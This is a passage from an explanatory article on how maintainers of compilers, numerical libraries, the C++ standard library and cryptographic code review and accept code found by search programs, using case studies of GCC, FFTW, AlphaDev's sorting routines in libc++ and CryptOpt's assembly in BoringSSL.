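# How maintainers review and adopt machine-discovered code for critical infrastructure

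## What machine-discovered code is and how a project decides to accept it

Machine-discovered code is code found by a search program, a learning system or a language model rather than written by a person. Compilers have contained some since at least 1992. Some of it is in critical infrastructure, meaning shared code whose failure would affect very many systems, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and the software that runs data centres. A fault in a compiler, for example, can turn up in any program built with it, including the next version of the compiler. The maintainers of these projects have the authority to accept or refuse changes.

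Programs can discover code in several ways. Exhaustive search tries every instruction sequence in order of length, starting with one instruction, until it finds one that does the job. Random search makes small random changes to a working program and keeps those that look promising. Constraint solving expresses the problem as conditions on which instruction goes in each slot and which value each register holds, then uses a solver to find an arrangement that meets them all. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and reward to build programs step by step, as in AlphaDev, whose sorting routines went into a C++ standard library. Language models write whole programs and revise them when they fail tests or run slowly. A superoptimizer is any program that searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence for a given job.

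### From submission to release

A patch is a proposed change to a project's code, written as a list of lines to remove and lines to add. On GitHub it arrives as a pull request, while some older projects take patches by email. GCC, the GNU compiler for C and other languages, is one of these older projects. In December 2021, its mailing list received a small patch for the expression `a + (b <= c)`, which adds one to `a` if `b` is at most `c`. GCC was producing four instructions for this expression on PowerPC processors, and the patch (Sayle (2021), in *[take,#2] PR target/43892*) reduced that to two.

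The submission included the compiler's output before and after the change, the bug report it addressed (open since April 2010), a list of every changed file and two new test programs. Sayle had no PowerPC machine, so the automated tests ran on one that the project lends to contributors. The tests were a bootstrap, in which the compiler compiles itself, and the full test suite, which showed no new failures. Sayle then asked in the email for permission to merge the patch into the mainline, the copy of the code from which releases come. Normally, a maintainer then approves the patch, someone merges it, the next release contains it, and operating-system distributors build their software with that release.

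This patch was approved and then stalled. Segher Boessenkool, who also works on GCC's PowerPC code, asked whether it worked on Power10, a newer processor that represents carries differently. Answering him required changes to other parts of the compiler, and meanwhile GCC entered the late stage of its release cycle. Twenty months later, Sayle (2023), in *[Bug target/43892] PowerPC suboptimal "add with carry" optimization*, explained that the patch "got lost in the backlog". He still believed it was sound but had no time to recheck it on several kinds of PowerPC, and he asked IBM's developers to take it over.

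Boessenkool's question was reasonable, because whoever merges a patch takes on years of maintenance. The contributor may leave, and whenever new processors appear or the surrounding code changes, somebody has to check whether the old code still works. Users also come to depend on undocumented behaviour, such as the order in which a routine returns equal items, so a later change can be correct and still break their programs.

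### Four grounds for acceptance

A maintainer can accept code because a person has read and understood it. Reading provides more than the other grounds for acceptance do, because the reader learns why the code works, whether it fits the rest of the project, and how to repair it. It is also the first to become impractical as code gets longer. A patient reader can follow a dozen odd instructions but not two thousand lines of unbroken arithmetic, and readers miss things even in short code.

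Tests scale much better, and they run again on every later change with almost no human attention. In differential testing, a program runs the new code and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the results. A failed test is conclusive, but passing shows only that the measured property held for the inputs tried. For example, Sayle's two test programs compile three short functions and look for the instruction `addze` in the output. A compiler that emitted `addze` but subtracted the wrong way round would pass both, and the rest of the suite would have to catch the error. Cryptographic code should also be constant-time, meaning that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Otherwise, an attacker who measures the timing may recover a key, even from a routine that always gives the right answer. Comparing outputs cannot check this property.

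Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that code meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification states precisely what the code must do. An equivalence checker determines whether two pieces of code always behave the same way, or reports that the result is inconclusive. Projects that use an untrusted code generator can check each output this way instead of proving the generator itself correct, a method known as translation validation. Every such check depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to be valid, such as the model of the processor. A proof can still succeed when that model is wrong or the specification omits timing.

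The remaining ground for accepting code is trust in a person. Maintainers cannot recheck everything, so they rely on a contributor's track record, and they want someone to contact when the code breaks. A good track record is evidence that the contributor is careful, but it doesn't prove that a particular line is correct. Projects therefore also record the code's provenance, which covers where it came from, which tools made it and who vouches for it. Linux contributors, for example, add a Signed-off-by line to certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit a patch. A search program has no track record and can't be contacted about problems, so for machine-discovered code, maintainers have to place this trust entirely in the person who submits it.

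### Two instructions found by search

A superoptimizer had found the pair of instructions in Sayle's patch nearly thirty years earlier. The idea goes back to Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer*, which described a program that took the compiled code of a small function and tried all combinations of instructions, shortest first, until one computed the same thing. For the function that returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number, a Sun compiler produced nine instructions, while the search found a four-instruction version with no jumps.

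Massalin's first version used an exact equivalence check. It turned each candidate into a Boolean formula and compared formulas term by term, which limited it to about 40 candidates a second and programs of three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few chosen inputs. For the sign function these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. The new version could test 50,000 candidates a second and find programs of twelve instructions in several hours. Passing these tests did not guarantee that a program was correct, since 2,049 values are about one in two million of the numbers that fit in a 32-bit register. Massalin therefore inspected the programs that passed by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one.

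Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, built a portable successor, the GNU superoptimizer, which simulates each instruction in C where Massalin's program ran it on the real processor. They wanted GCC to avoid conditional jumps on IBM's RS/6000, the forerunner of PowerPC, where a jump taken right after a comparison could cost three cycles. Some of the processor's architects had led them to believe that jump-free sequences did not exist for many comparisons. The search turned up sequences of at most three instructions for all sixteen, each within seconds. For `a + (b <= c)` on unsigned numbers it needed only two:

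```
sf   r0,r4,r5
aze  r6,r3
```

Here `a` is in register r3, `b` is in r4, `c` is in r5, and the result goes in r6. The instruction `sf` subtracts `b` from `c` by adding `c`, the bitwise complement of `b`, and 1. In 32 bits the complement of `b` is 2³² − 1 − `b`, so the full sum is 2³² + `c` − `b`. If the sum is at least 2³², it doesn't fit in the register and the carry bit becomes 1; otherwise the carry bit is 0. The instruction `aze` then adds the carry bit to `a`, and the code never uses the difference `c` − `b`.

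| a | b | c | Full sum | Carry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 2³² + 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2³² − 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2³² | 1 | 11 |

The search program tested candidates in much the same way. It picked random input values, computed the correct answer from a one-line C definition, and simulated each sequence on those values as the sequence grew. It discarded any finished sequence that gave a different answer and ran a longer test on the rest, first on typical values and then on more random ones. The typical values matter because random ones can miss some errors. For example, a sequence that computed `b < c` by mistake would give a wrong answer only when `b` and `c` are equal, which happens about once in four billion tries with random 32-bit numbers.

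Three 32-bit inputs have 2⁹⁶ combinations, so no test could cover them all. Granlund and Kenner had never found an incorrect sequence, but they still warned that someone should check each one by hand. For this pair, the check is a one-line proof that holds for every input: 2³² + `c` − `b` is at least 2³² exactly when `b` is at most `c`.

It holds on the RS/6000, but on Intel's 80386 the carry bit after a subtraction has the opposite meaning, a borrow, so the same two steps would add one when `b` is greater than `c`. Granlund and Kenner report that this difference surprised a proficient programmer who had written compilers for both machines. The meaning of the carry bit is part of the trusted base, and their superoptimizer defined it in a few lines of C that somebody had to get right.

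Granlund and Kenner added the result to GCC by hand. Where several sequences were equally short, they preferred those that accept constants, need few spare registers and can write the answer over an input. They then wrote a pattern, an entry in GCC's description of the processor that pairs an expression with the assembler text to print for it. The pattern declared its inputs, its result and one spare register, but not that it also overwrites the carry bit. This omission was harmless as long as every use of the carry began and ended inside a single pattern.

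Other people maintained the pattern. Edelsohn (2005), in *[PATCH, committed] More PowerPC SCC patterns converted to mode macros*, converted it and twelve related patterns to a newer notation after a bootstrap and a run of the regression tests. In 2014 Boessenkool wanted GCC to treat instructions that set the carry bit (CA) and instructions that use it as separate steps. Any pattern that changed the carry without declaring it could then overwrite a value that another step was about to read. Boessenkool (2014), in *[PATCH 07/10] rs6000*, therefore replaced all the remaining patterns that "clobber CA without telling the compiler". The patch removed 1,195 lines, including the 1992 pair, and added 400. The new general rule uses three instructions for the comparison and a fourth for an ordinary addition, which is the code Sayle complained about in 2021. Sayle's version restores the pair under its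 newer names, `subfc` and `addze`, with an extra line declaring the change to the carry.

The discovered arithmetic never needed correcting, but the description that people had written around it became outdated, and some of that description was outside GCC. C programs can contain their own snippets of assembly, and programmers did not have to mention the carry bit in them while GCC ignored it. Boessenkool's series includes a patch that makes the compiler assume that every such snippet overwrites the carry bit.

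### FFTW: reading the generator and testing its output

Nobody could have checked FFTW one sequence at a time. FFTW is a widely used free library for the discrete Fourier transform, which turns n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies:

Y[k] = Σ X[j] ω^(jk), summed over j from 0 to n − 1, with ω = e^(−2πi/n)

A program called genfft wrote about 95 per cent of the library. *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler* (Frigo, 1999) describes how it works. Genfft takes a single number, n, and produces a C routine for transforms of that size, which Frigo calls a codelet. It starts from a textbook algorithm in near-mathematical notation and runs it on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a graph of additions and multiplications. It then simplifies the graph with algebraic rules, orders the operations to suit the processor's registers, and prints the result as C.

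Some of genfft's output was new to its author, Frigo. For n = 13, the best published form of the method that genfft starts from takes 214 additions and 76 multiplications, while the generated code takes 176 and 68. Frigo traced the saving to steps hidden in the graph of the form a = x + y, b = x − y, c = a + b, which genfft shortens to c = 2x when a and b are not used elsewhere. This simplification is elementary, but it was absent from the published version. Genfft also derived versions for real-valued signals that Frigo had not seen in the literature.

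The codelet for n = 64 runs to about 2,400 lines, with 912 additions and 248 multiplications, so people review its generator, genfft, instead. They read the textbook algorithms and algebraic rules inside it, both of which are short. Frigo found correctness "surprisingly easy" to achieve for this reason, and noted that the rare bugs in the generator were impossible to miss because they made the output completely wrong. This approach only works if people can understand the generator, which rules out a neural network, whereas translation validation works even when the generator is opaque.

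FFTW tests the output too. Computing the sum above directly takes on the order of n² operations, which is slow for large n. The test code in *verify-lib.c* (Frigo, 2006) instead checks three properties that a correct transform must have, following a method that Funda Ergün published in 1995.

- **Linearity.** Transforming a mixture αA + βB must give the same mixture of the two separate transforms.
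- **Impulse.** An input that is zero everywhere except in its first place must give an output with the same value in every place.
- **Shift.** Rotating the input by one place must multiply each output by a known power of ω.

For n = 2, the transform of (p, q) is (p + q, p − q). The impulse (1, 0) gives (1, 1), as required, and swapping p and q changes only the sign of the second output. Only one function has all three properties. The impulse property determines the output for a 1 in the first position, and the shift property extends this to a 1 in any other position. Every input is a weighted sum of such impulses, so linearity determines the output for all other inputs.

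The program checks each property on random inputs, so a pass is very strong evidence but not a proof. To catch a routine that handles the impulse as a special case, the program also splits the impulse into a random array and the remainder, transforms both, and checks that the results add up to the known answer. Random inputs are more convincing here than they were for the comparison sequences because a codelet is straight-line arithmetic with no branches. A wrong constant or sign therefore spoils almost every output, not just a rare case like `b` = `c`. Because floating-point arithmetic rounds, the results need only agree within a tolerance. FFTW's developers measure the rounding error in a separate test, by comparing the output with a slow transform in arbitrary-precision arithmetic, according to *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (Johnson and Frigo, 2008).

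The generated files record how they were made. The file *n1_3.c* (2006), a codelet for n = 3 in Debian's copy of FFTW, opens with a warning not to edit it, the date, and the genfft command that produced it. Maintainers make changes in the generator instead. When Frigo and Johnson noticed that C compilers loaded a constant and its negative separately, they added a rule to make all constants positive and regenerated the codelets, which then ran 10 to 15 per cent faster. They point out that making the same change by hand would have meant tracking down minus signs in tens of thousands of lines of code.

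## AlphaDev's sorting routines in the C++ standard library

FFTW's developers could read their generator, so they could fix its output by fixing the generator. AlphaDev, built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, can't be read in the same way because a neural network guides its search, and inspecting the network's weights does not show why an instruction is there. When DeepMind offered AlphaDev's sorting routines to a C++ standard library in January 2022, the reviewers therefore had only the routines to examine.

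AlphaDev's sorting routines went into libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library. When a program calls `std::sort` on a long list, the function splits the list into smaller and smaller parts and passes any part of three, four or five elements to a routine written for that length. Sorting one long list runs these routines many times, so the effects of a speedup or a mistake in them would add up.

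### The assembly game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes the search as a single-player game. Each move adds one processor instruction to the end of a program. The game runs the unfinished program on test inputs, compares the outputs with the correctly sorted results, and gives a reward based on both correctness and speed. The player is a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a tree search looks ahead from them. Training took at most two days.

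For the routines that later went into libc++, the speed reward was a penalty on program length. This was reasonable because those programs contain no branches, and in programs without branches, length and running time rose almost in step (a correlation of at least 0.98 for three to seven elements). A branch is a jump that depends on a comparison. Processors guess which way it will go and lose time when they guess wrong, which happens often on random data. For programs with branches, length was not a reliable guide to running time, so the team rewarded measured running time instead.

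The best human-written routines were sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparators that each compare the values at two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. These routines avoid branches by using conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. AlphaDev's routines used 17 instructions instead of 18 for three elements, and 42 instead of 46 for five. For four elements, both versions used 28.

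Reinforcement learning was not essential to these results. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried random search, which found routines as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five elements, using less computation, when it started from an ordinary sorting network. It failed to find the shortest routines when it started from scratch. AlphaDev did better on routines with branches, but DeepMind did not submit those to libc++.

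### One instruction fewer

Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, breaks down the network's 18 instructions. Three load the values from memory and three store them back. Each of the three comparators takes four more: one copy to a temporary register, one comparison and two conditional moves. By the same count, a four-element network with five comparators takes 28 instructions, and a five-element network with nine comparators takes 46.

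Call the three values x, y and z, in the order in which they arrive. The routine first puts y and z in order with a normal comparator. The other two comparators then take eight instructions, with t as the temporary register:

```
t = z
compare x with z
if x > z:    z = x
if x <= z:   t = x
x = t                  <- AlphaDev's version omits this
compare t with y
if y <= t:   x = y
if y <= t:   y = t
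```

After the fourth line, z holds the larger of the old x and z, and t holds the smaller. The fifth line copies t into x, and the last three lines swap x and y if necessary. Without the fifth line, x keeps its old value, which looks like an error whenever t came from z.

Omitting the copy is safe because y and z were already in order, so the copy would not affect the result. If t is less than y, it cannot have come from z, which is at least as large as y. It must have come from x, which is still in first place. If t is not less than y, y overwrites first place anyway.

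| Input | After ordering y and z | t | z | Is t < y? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | no | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | no | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | yes | 1, 2, 3 |

The same trick applies in three places in the five-element network and cuts the routine from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev's best program had 42, but DeepMind submitted one with 43 because it led to a more efficient C++ version. The four-element network has no suitable pair of comparators, so the four-element routine DeepMind submitted is a plain sorting network with nothing new in it.

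DeepMind's engineers worked out the logic from the assembly and rewrote it by hand as short C++ functions. Reviewers could therefore read the trick in six lines, with a comment stating the condition it depends on, instead of having to approve a block of machine-written instructions.

### Why thirteen tests are enough

Testing a three-element sorting routine on 13 inputs is enough to establish whether it is correct, whereas Massalin could not be sure of candidate programs even after running them on 2,049 consecutive integers. A sorting routine does no arithmetic on its values. It only compares them and moves them around, so its comparisons have the same outcomes on 3, 1, 2 as on 900, −5, 40, and if it sorts one list correctly, it also sorts the other.

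Testing one input for each possible arrangement is therefore enough. Three values have 13 arrangements. If all three differ, there are six. If exactly two are equal, there are another six, because there are three ways to choose the pair and it can be above or below the third value. The last arrangement has all three equal. For five values the total is 541, according to the supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper.

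The tests need to include arrangements with ties. A faulty program might move one value if the comparison gives "less" and another if it gives "greater", but move neither when the two are equal. Such a program can pass all six tests that have no ties.

Testing only sequences of zeros and ones requires fewer tests, but it can miss errors in AlphaDev's programs. Under a classical theorem, a sorting network that sorts every such sequence will sort any input, which reduces the tests for five elements from 541 to 32. But AlphaDev can place its conditional moves anywhere, so its programs need not be sorting networks. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the theorem holds for a restricted class of programs and used that class to search for routines for six to eight elements.

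The argument for 13 tests has one condition. C++ lets the caller supply a comparator, a function that decides whether one element should come before another, and its answers have to be consistent. The language requires a strict weak ordering:

- No element comes before itself.
- If a comes before b, then b does not come before a.
- If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c.
- If neither of a and b comes first, and neither of b and c, then neither of a and c does.

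"Less than" on whole numbers meets all four requirements. "Less than or equal" is an easy mistake to make, but it breaks the first requirement because 2 ≤ 2 is true.

### The review of patch D118029

The patch reached LLVM's review site on 24 January 2022. The description in Gelmi (2022), *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, disclosed that reinforcement learning had generated the functions. This disclosure came four years before LLVM's 2026 policy on AI contributions. Gelmi, who worked on AlphaDev, reported faster sorting of random integers on Intel, ARM and AMD processors. The patch changed the file that contains `std::sort` but did not change any tests.

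The reviewers asked questions that any patch to `std::sort` might get. Two days later, in the same thread, O'Dwyer (2022) noticed that the new code seemed to copy the comparator unnecessarily. A comparator can carry data, so copying it on every call may be slow. libc++ has a test that counts such copies, but no test had failed. On 10 February O'Dwyer found more copies in the revised version and asked Gelmi to find out why the test was still passing. He guessed that the test's input values happened to avoid the new code.

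The merged patch suggests a simpler reason the test passed. The old test sorted an array of pointers, and the new routines only accepted numbers, so the test could never have reached them. It took a reader who expected a failure to notice this. Gelmi rewrote the test so that it can run with different element types.

Much of the discussion was about which types should use the new routines. Nikolas Klauser, another reviewer, asked why Gelmi had limited them to integers, in an exchange that Dionne (2022), later in the thread, quotes at length. Gelmi extended them to floating-point numbers. Klauser then suggested including any small type that is simple to copy, such as `std::optional<int>`, an integer that may be absent. Gelmi tried it. On an Intel processor the speed hardly changed, but on ARM sorting became slower:

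| Elements | Change in time on ARM, `optional<int>` |
|---|---|
| 3 | +2.4% |
| 4 | +14.5% |
| 5 | +13.5% |
| 16 | +5.7% |

Gelmi explained that the compiler did not produce conditional moves for this type. The C++ functions only suggest conditional moves, and the compiler decides whether to use them. The patch therefore could not guarantee part of what AlphaDev had optimised, and the library kept the old code for optional values.

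O'Dwyer also wanted to include pointers. Gelmi objected that programs often sort pointers with a complicated comparator, and that the new routines call the comparator more often on average than the old ones. O'Dwyer restated this as four cases, integers or pointers with a simple or a complicated comparator, and asked whether the patch covered integers with both kinds of comparator. Gelmi answered "You are correct" but then described a patch that covered only simple comparators. The condition in the code at that point depended only on the element type, so an array of integers with a slow custom comparator would have gone through the new routines.

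On 21 February O'Dwyer suggested putting the patch on hold. He disliked how much it changed the copy-counting test, and he wanted `ranges::sort`, a second sorting function that libc++ would soon need, to be finished first. Klauser (2022) replied that he would not start on that function for four to six months and that its review might take months more.

The decision lay with Louis Dionne, a libc++ maintainer. He wrote on 23 March that he was still trying to understand all the implications, and he asked again whether the optimisation would make sorting slower when ordinary numbers were compared with a slow comparator. If so, he suggested that the library use the new code only with trivial comparators such as its own `std::less`. He also wrote that the existing tests for `std::sort` "might be lacking quite a bit", and he asked for tests on non-numeric types and on data not stored in one continuous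 block of memory.

Klauser merged the patch on 8 April 2022, after he and Dionne approved it. Gelmi's final version changed four files, and nearly three quarters of the changed lines were in two test files.

### A comparator that loses a value

Dionne's question was about speed, but his suggestion also closed off a way to lose data. In the merged C++, the step that follows the ordering of y and z comes down to this, where `before` is the comparator:

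```
r = before(z, x)
t = r ? z : x
z = r ? x : z
r = before(t, y)
x = r ? x : y
y = r ? y : t
```

The notation `r ? z : x` means z if r is true and x otherwise. Suppose a programmer sorts 5, 2, 2 with "less than or equal" as the comparator. The first step compares the two 2s and leaves them in place. Then 2 ≤ 5 is true, so t becomes 2 and z becomes 5. Next, 2 ≤ 2 is also true, so x stays 5 and y stays 2. The result is 5, 2, 5, with one of the 2s replaced by a second 5.

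This happens because the copy `x = t` is omitted. With that copy, x would hold 2 by then and the result would be 2, 2, 5. The old libc++ routine also returns 2, 2, 5 for this input, and it can never lose a value because it only swaps elements.

The merged patch uses this code only with the library's own "less" and "greater" comparators, which it identifies with a check called `__is_simple_comparator`. Any other comparator, including a hand-written `<=`, uses the old routines. The elements must also be numbers no larger than a pointer, stored in one continuous block. The earlier condition tested only the elements, so an array of integers sorted with `<=` would have qualified.

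A list of floating-point numbers still breaks the fourth rule of a strict weak ordering, even with the library's own comparator, if it contains NaN ("not a number"), which is neither less than nor greater than anything. `std::sort` may then leave the list out of order. However, the three-element routine can't lose a value, because a loss requires z to come before y, and the first step has just ensured that it does not.

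### Where the speed came from

DeepMind's announcement, Mankowitz and Michi (2023), *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, gives improvements of up to 70 per cent for short sequences and about 1.7 per cent for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The supplement to the *Nature* paper has the full measurements. For 32-bit unsigned integers, the reduction in running time compared with the old libc++ was as follows:

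| Elements | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | not significant |

The 1.7 per cent figure is for ARM. Results for other combinations of processor and data type ranged from 2.8 per cent faster, for 64-bit integers on AMD, to 1.2 per cent slower, for floating-point numbers on Intel.

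Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains to both branchless code and AlphaDev's shortcut, but Kutenin thinks nearly all the gain came from removing the branches. The old libc++ routines were full of `if` statements, and an ordinary sorting network would have removed those too. He adds that the shortcut saves a register copy, which modern processors overlap with other work so well that removing it is unlikely to affect a benchmark result.

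The table supports him. The four-element routine contains no discovered shortcut, yet its running time fell more than the three-element routine's on all three processors. The human benchmarks in the *Nature* paper, at 18, 28 and 46 instructions, are sorting networks, whereas the 70 per cent figure is relative to libc++'s old code. A programmer could have achieved most of this improvement by hand years earlier, but nobody had contributed it.

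Whether the small routines help depends on the sorting algorithm that uses them. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) reports that adding C versions of them to a simple quicksort slowed it from 275 to 255 megabytes a second. But *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports that building AlphaDev's networks into quicksort gave a speedup of 1.5 times over the classical version on already sorted arrays of 10,000 elements.

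### Changing std::sort for all of Google

While the AlphaDev patch was under review, Kutenin and colleagues at Google were working on a much broader change to `std::sort`. It altered how the function splits long lists and made sorting random data 20 to 30 per cent faster. Most of the effort went into dealing with programs that depended on the old algorithm.

The C++ standard doesn't specify the order in which `std::sort` leaves equal elements, such as two people with the same surname in a list sorted by surname, but many programs relied on it. Kutenin cites Hyrum's law, which says that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. At Google, many of these dependencies were in golden tests, which compare a program's whole output with a saved copy and fail if there is any difference.

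To find code that relied on the order of equal elements, the team added a debugging mode to libc++ that shuffles a list at random before sorting it. This makes such code start to fail, while correct code still produces a valid result. Dozens of runs of all of Google's tests turned up a couple of thousand tests that depended on that order, and fixing them took about a year. Some only needed a new saved copy of the expected output. In others, the team replaced `std::sort` with `std::stable_sort`, which keeps equal elements in their original order but ran 10 to 15 per cent slower. In a few places, the team had to restore the old algorithm to give the code's owners time to migrate.

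The work also uncovered several hundred bugs, some critical. Many came from invalid comparators. With one of these, a program sorted 30 elements without trouble but crashed on 31, because libc++ switched to a different method at that length. Testing only short lists would have missed the crash. Fully checking a comparator means checking every group of three elements, which is too slow for long lists, so the team checked groups from at most 20 elements per call.

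Some users outside Google still had invalid comparators that made the new `std::sort` read past the end of a list, according to LLVM's change log for the sorting code. The maintainers withdrew the optimisation from LLVM 16 in 2023. Dionne then added assertions where such a read could happen, although he estimated that 99.9 per cent of users leave assertions off. Kutenin contributed checks for strict weak ordering a few months later. Since January 2024, libc++ has had checks with little overhead against out-of-bounds reads in its fast hardened mode and more thorough checks of the comparator in its debug mode.

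The AlphaDev patch mostly avoided these problems. The order of two equal integers doesn't matter, because they are indistinguishable. The one exception among floating-point numbers is 0.0 and −0.0, which compare as equal but can be told apart. Custom comparators, which caused most of the trouble, never reached the new routines. Dionne's restriction made the patch less widely useful, but it also avoided most of the hidden dependencies that took Google a year to deal with.

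### The code since 2022

In 2024, libc++ still had two sets of small sorting routines, the old ones and the branchless ones. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) gave them common names and replaced the list of approved comparators with a more general check for whether a comparator amounts to a plain `<` or `>`. The change kept AlphaDev's shortcut, with the same six steps.

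Klauser merged the change on 27 August 2024. Dionne reverted it on 20 September because it had caused a slowdown. Klauser restored it on 30 October, explaining that it was slower for small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown for larger ones, so was worthwhile overall. The change log has no further entries about it up to January 2025.

The refactoring also contains a small mistake. Klauser made the three-element routines, and the two functions used to build the branchless one, return a value that says whether they changed the order of the elements. For AlphaDev's shortcut, the version posted on the day of the merge returns `!r1 || !r2`, where r1 and r2 are the results of the two comparisons. This is false only if both comparisons are true, which can't happen with a valid comparator. That is also why the copy was unnecessary. The function therefore always returns true, even for 1, 2, 3, where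 the routine with branches correctly returns false. The sorting calls in the patch ignore the value, so lists still come out in the right order. No test that looks only at sorted output could find the mistake, but someone who had just worked through the shortcut could quickly see it in the code.

### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that an exhaustive search of about 10³² programs had proved that no three-element sort could be shorter than AlphaDev's, which has 17 instructions. A month after their paper was published, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two shorter sorts, one with 14 instructions and a loop, and another with 15 instructions and no branches. The second makes all three comparisons first, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to look up each value's position in a small table. AlphaDev's sorting programs use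 only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, with no lookup table, so the claimed proof could at most cover programs of that kind.

Neri also wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Despite being shorter, AlphaDev's assembly took 7 to 29 per cent longer than his version on the two processors and two compilers he tried, once the benchmark's overhead was subtracted.

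Other search methods have also caught up with AlphaDev. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) used an enumerative search, which systematically tries possible programs and discards those that cannot lead to a best solution. They report that it ran on an ordinary laptop and found its routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev had on a cluster of specialised chips. They also established a tight lower bound on the length of a four-element routine and found a faster routine for a longer array. A company blog post, *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, describes a three-element sort that takes 13 to 41 per cent less time by using instructions that process several values at once.

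In 2023 Google also added a hash function discovered by AlphaDev to Abseil, its open-source collection of C++ code. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that determines where a program stores it. Mankowitz and Michi report that the new function is 30 per cent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. It is harder to check than a sort because a hash has no single correct output. A good hash function rarely gives two different inputs the same number, and testing 13 or 541 cases cannot establish this.

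## Randomly searched assembly in BoringSSL, checked by a verified program

In 2023, Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL accepted assembly that a program called CryptOpt had produced by making random changes and timing the results. The code's speed depends on the choice and order of more than a hundred instructions, so it can't be explained as briefly as AlphaDev's three-element sort, whose single trick DeepMind's engineers could show in six lines of C++. The evidence that the assembly is correct comes from an equivalence checker that itself has a machine-checked proof.

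### Why cryptographers write assembly

BoringSSL handles encrypted connections in Chrome and Android. It implements X25519, a method for a browser and a server to agree on a secret key. This takes thousands of multiplications modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Numbers this large don't fit in a 64-bit register, so the code can split each one into four words. Multiplying two of them takes 16 products of single words, which the code adds up in columns with carries, as in long multiplication. The result is eight words long. Because 2²⁵⁶ leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by the prime, the code can shorten the result by multiplying the upper four words by 38 and adding the product to the lower four.

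Compilers are not good at this kind of code. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues explain in *CryptOpt* that compilers concentrate on branches and loops, which this code doesn't have. The remaining work is to choose and order the instructions and decide which values stay in registers, and experts often do this better by hand than the compiler does. Compilers can also remove protections against timing attacks. Some of BoringSSL's C code uses bit masks to select one of two numbers without a branch that depends on a secret. It passes the masks through an empty snippet of assembly so that the compiler can't work out their values and introduce a branch.

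Handwritten assembly is hard to review because the code reuses registers for different values every few lines, and testing can miss errors in the carries. For instance, after the step that multiplies by 38, a fifth word holds a leftover of at most 38. The code multiplies this leftover by 38 again and adds the result to the other four words. If that addition overflows, the code must add one more 38. But it can overflow only when the four-word number is within 38 × 38 = 1,444 of 2²⁵⁶, which happens less than once in 2²⁴⁰ tries with random inputs. A routine without the last correction would almost certainly pass any feasible amount of random testing, but someone could deliberately construct inputs that make it give wrong results.

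### Random changes, timed on the processor

CryptOpt gets its input from Fiat Cryptography, which takes a prime and generates straight-line code for arithmetic modulo that prime. Fiat Cryptography resembles FFTW's genfft, but it comes with a correctness proof written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Fiat Cryptography normally prints C, which a compiler then translates into assembly. CryptOpt instead takes the list of operations from which the C is printed and translates it into assembly itself.

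The search starts from a correct program. CryptOpt puts the operations in a random order, as long as each one comes after the operations whose results it needs, and picks a suitable instruction for each at random. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Make one random change. This either moves an operation to another valid position or replaces an instruction with one that does the same job.
2. Run the old and new versions many times on the real processor, in a random order so that background noise affects both equally.
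3. Keep the new version if its median time is no worse. Otherwise, discard it.

Kuepper and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes X(Y + Z) + Z² + Y. Call the two words of the product X(Y + Z) p1 and p0, and the two words of Z² s1 and s0, with the upper word first. One random starting program ends like this:

```
low  = p0 + s0           produces carry c0
save c0
low  = low + Y           produces carry c1
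save c1
s1   = s1 + c0
high = p1 + s1
high = high + c1
```

The ordinary addition instructions share one carry flag, so the program has to save c0 before the next addition overwrites it. Moving the addition for the upper word to an earlier position avoids this:

```
low  = p0 + s0           produces carry c0
high = p1 + s1 + c0      takes c0 straight from the flag
low  = low + Y           produces carry c1
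high = high + c1         takes c1 straight from the flag
```

Another change removes an unnecessary instruction that clears the flag. Together, the two changes shorten the whole function from 18 instructions to 12.

In the experiments, each CryptOpt run tried 200,000 changes. It tried 1,000 on each of 20 starting programs, then the remaining 180,000 on the most promising one. The finished functions had between 57 and 1,253 instructions, whereas Massalin's exhaustive search stopped at about 12. But CryptOpt can't guarantee that its result is the fastest possible, and it doesn't look for new algorithms. Because it measures real running times and needs no model of the processor, people can run it on a new processor as soon as they have one.

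### Checking the output without trusting the search

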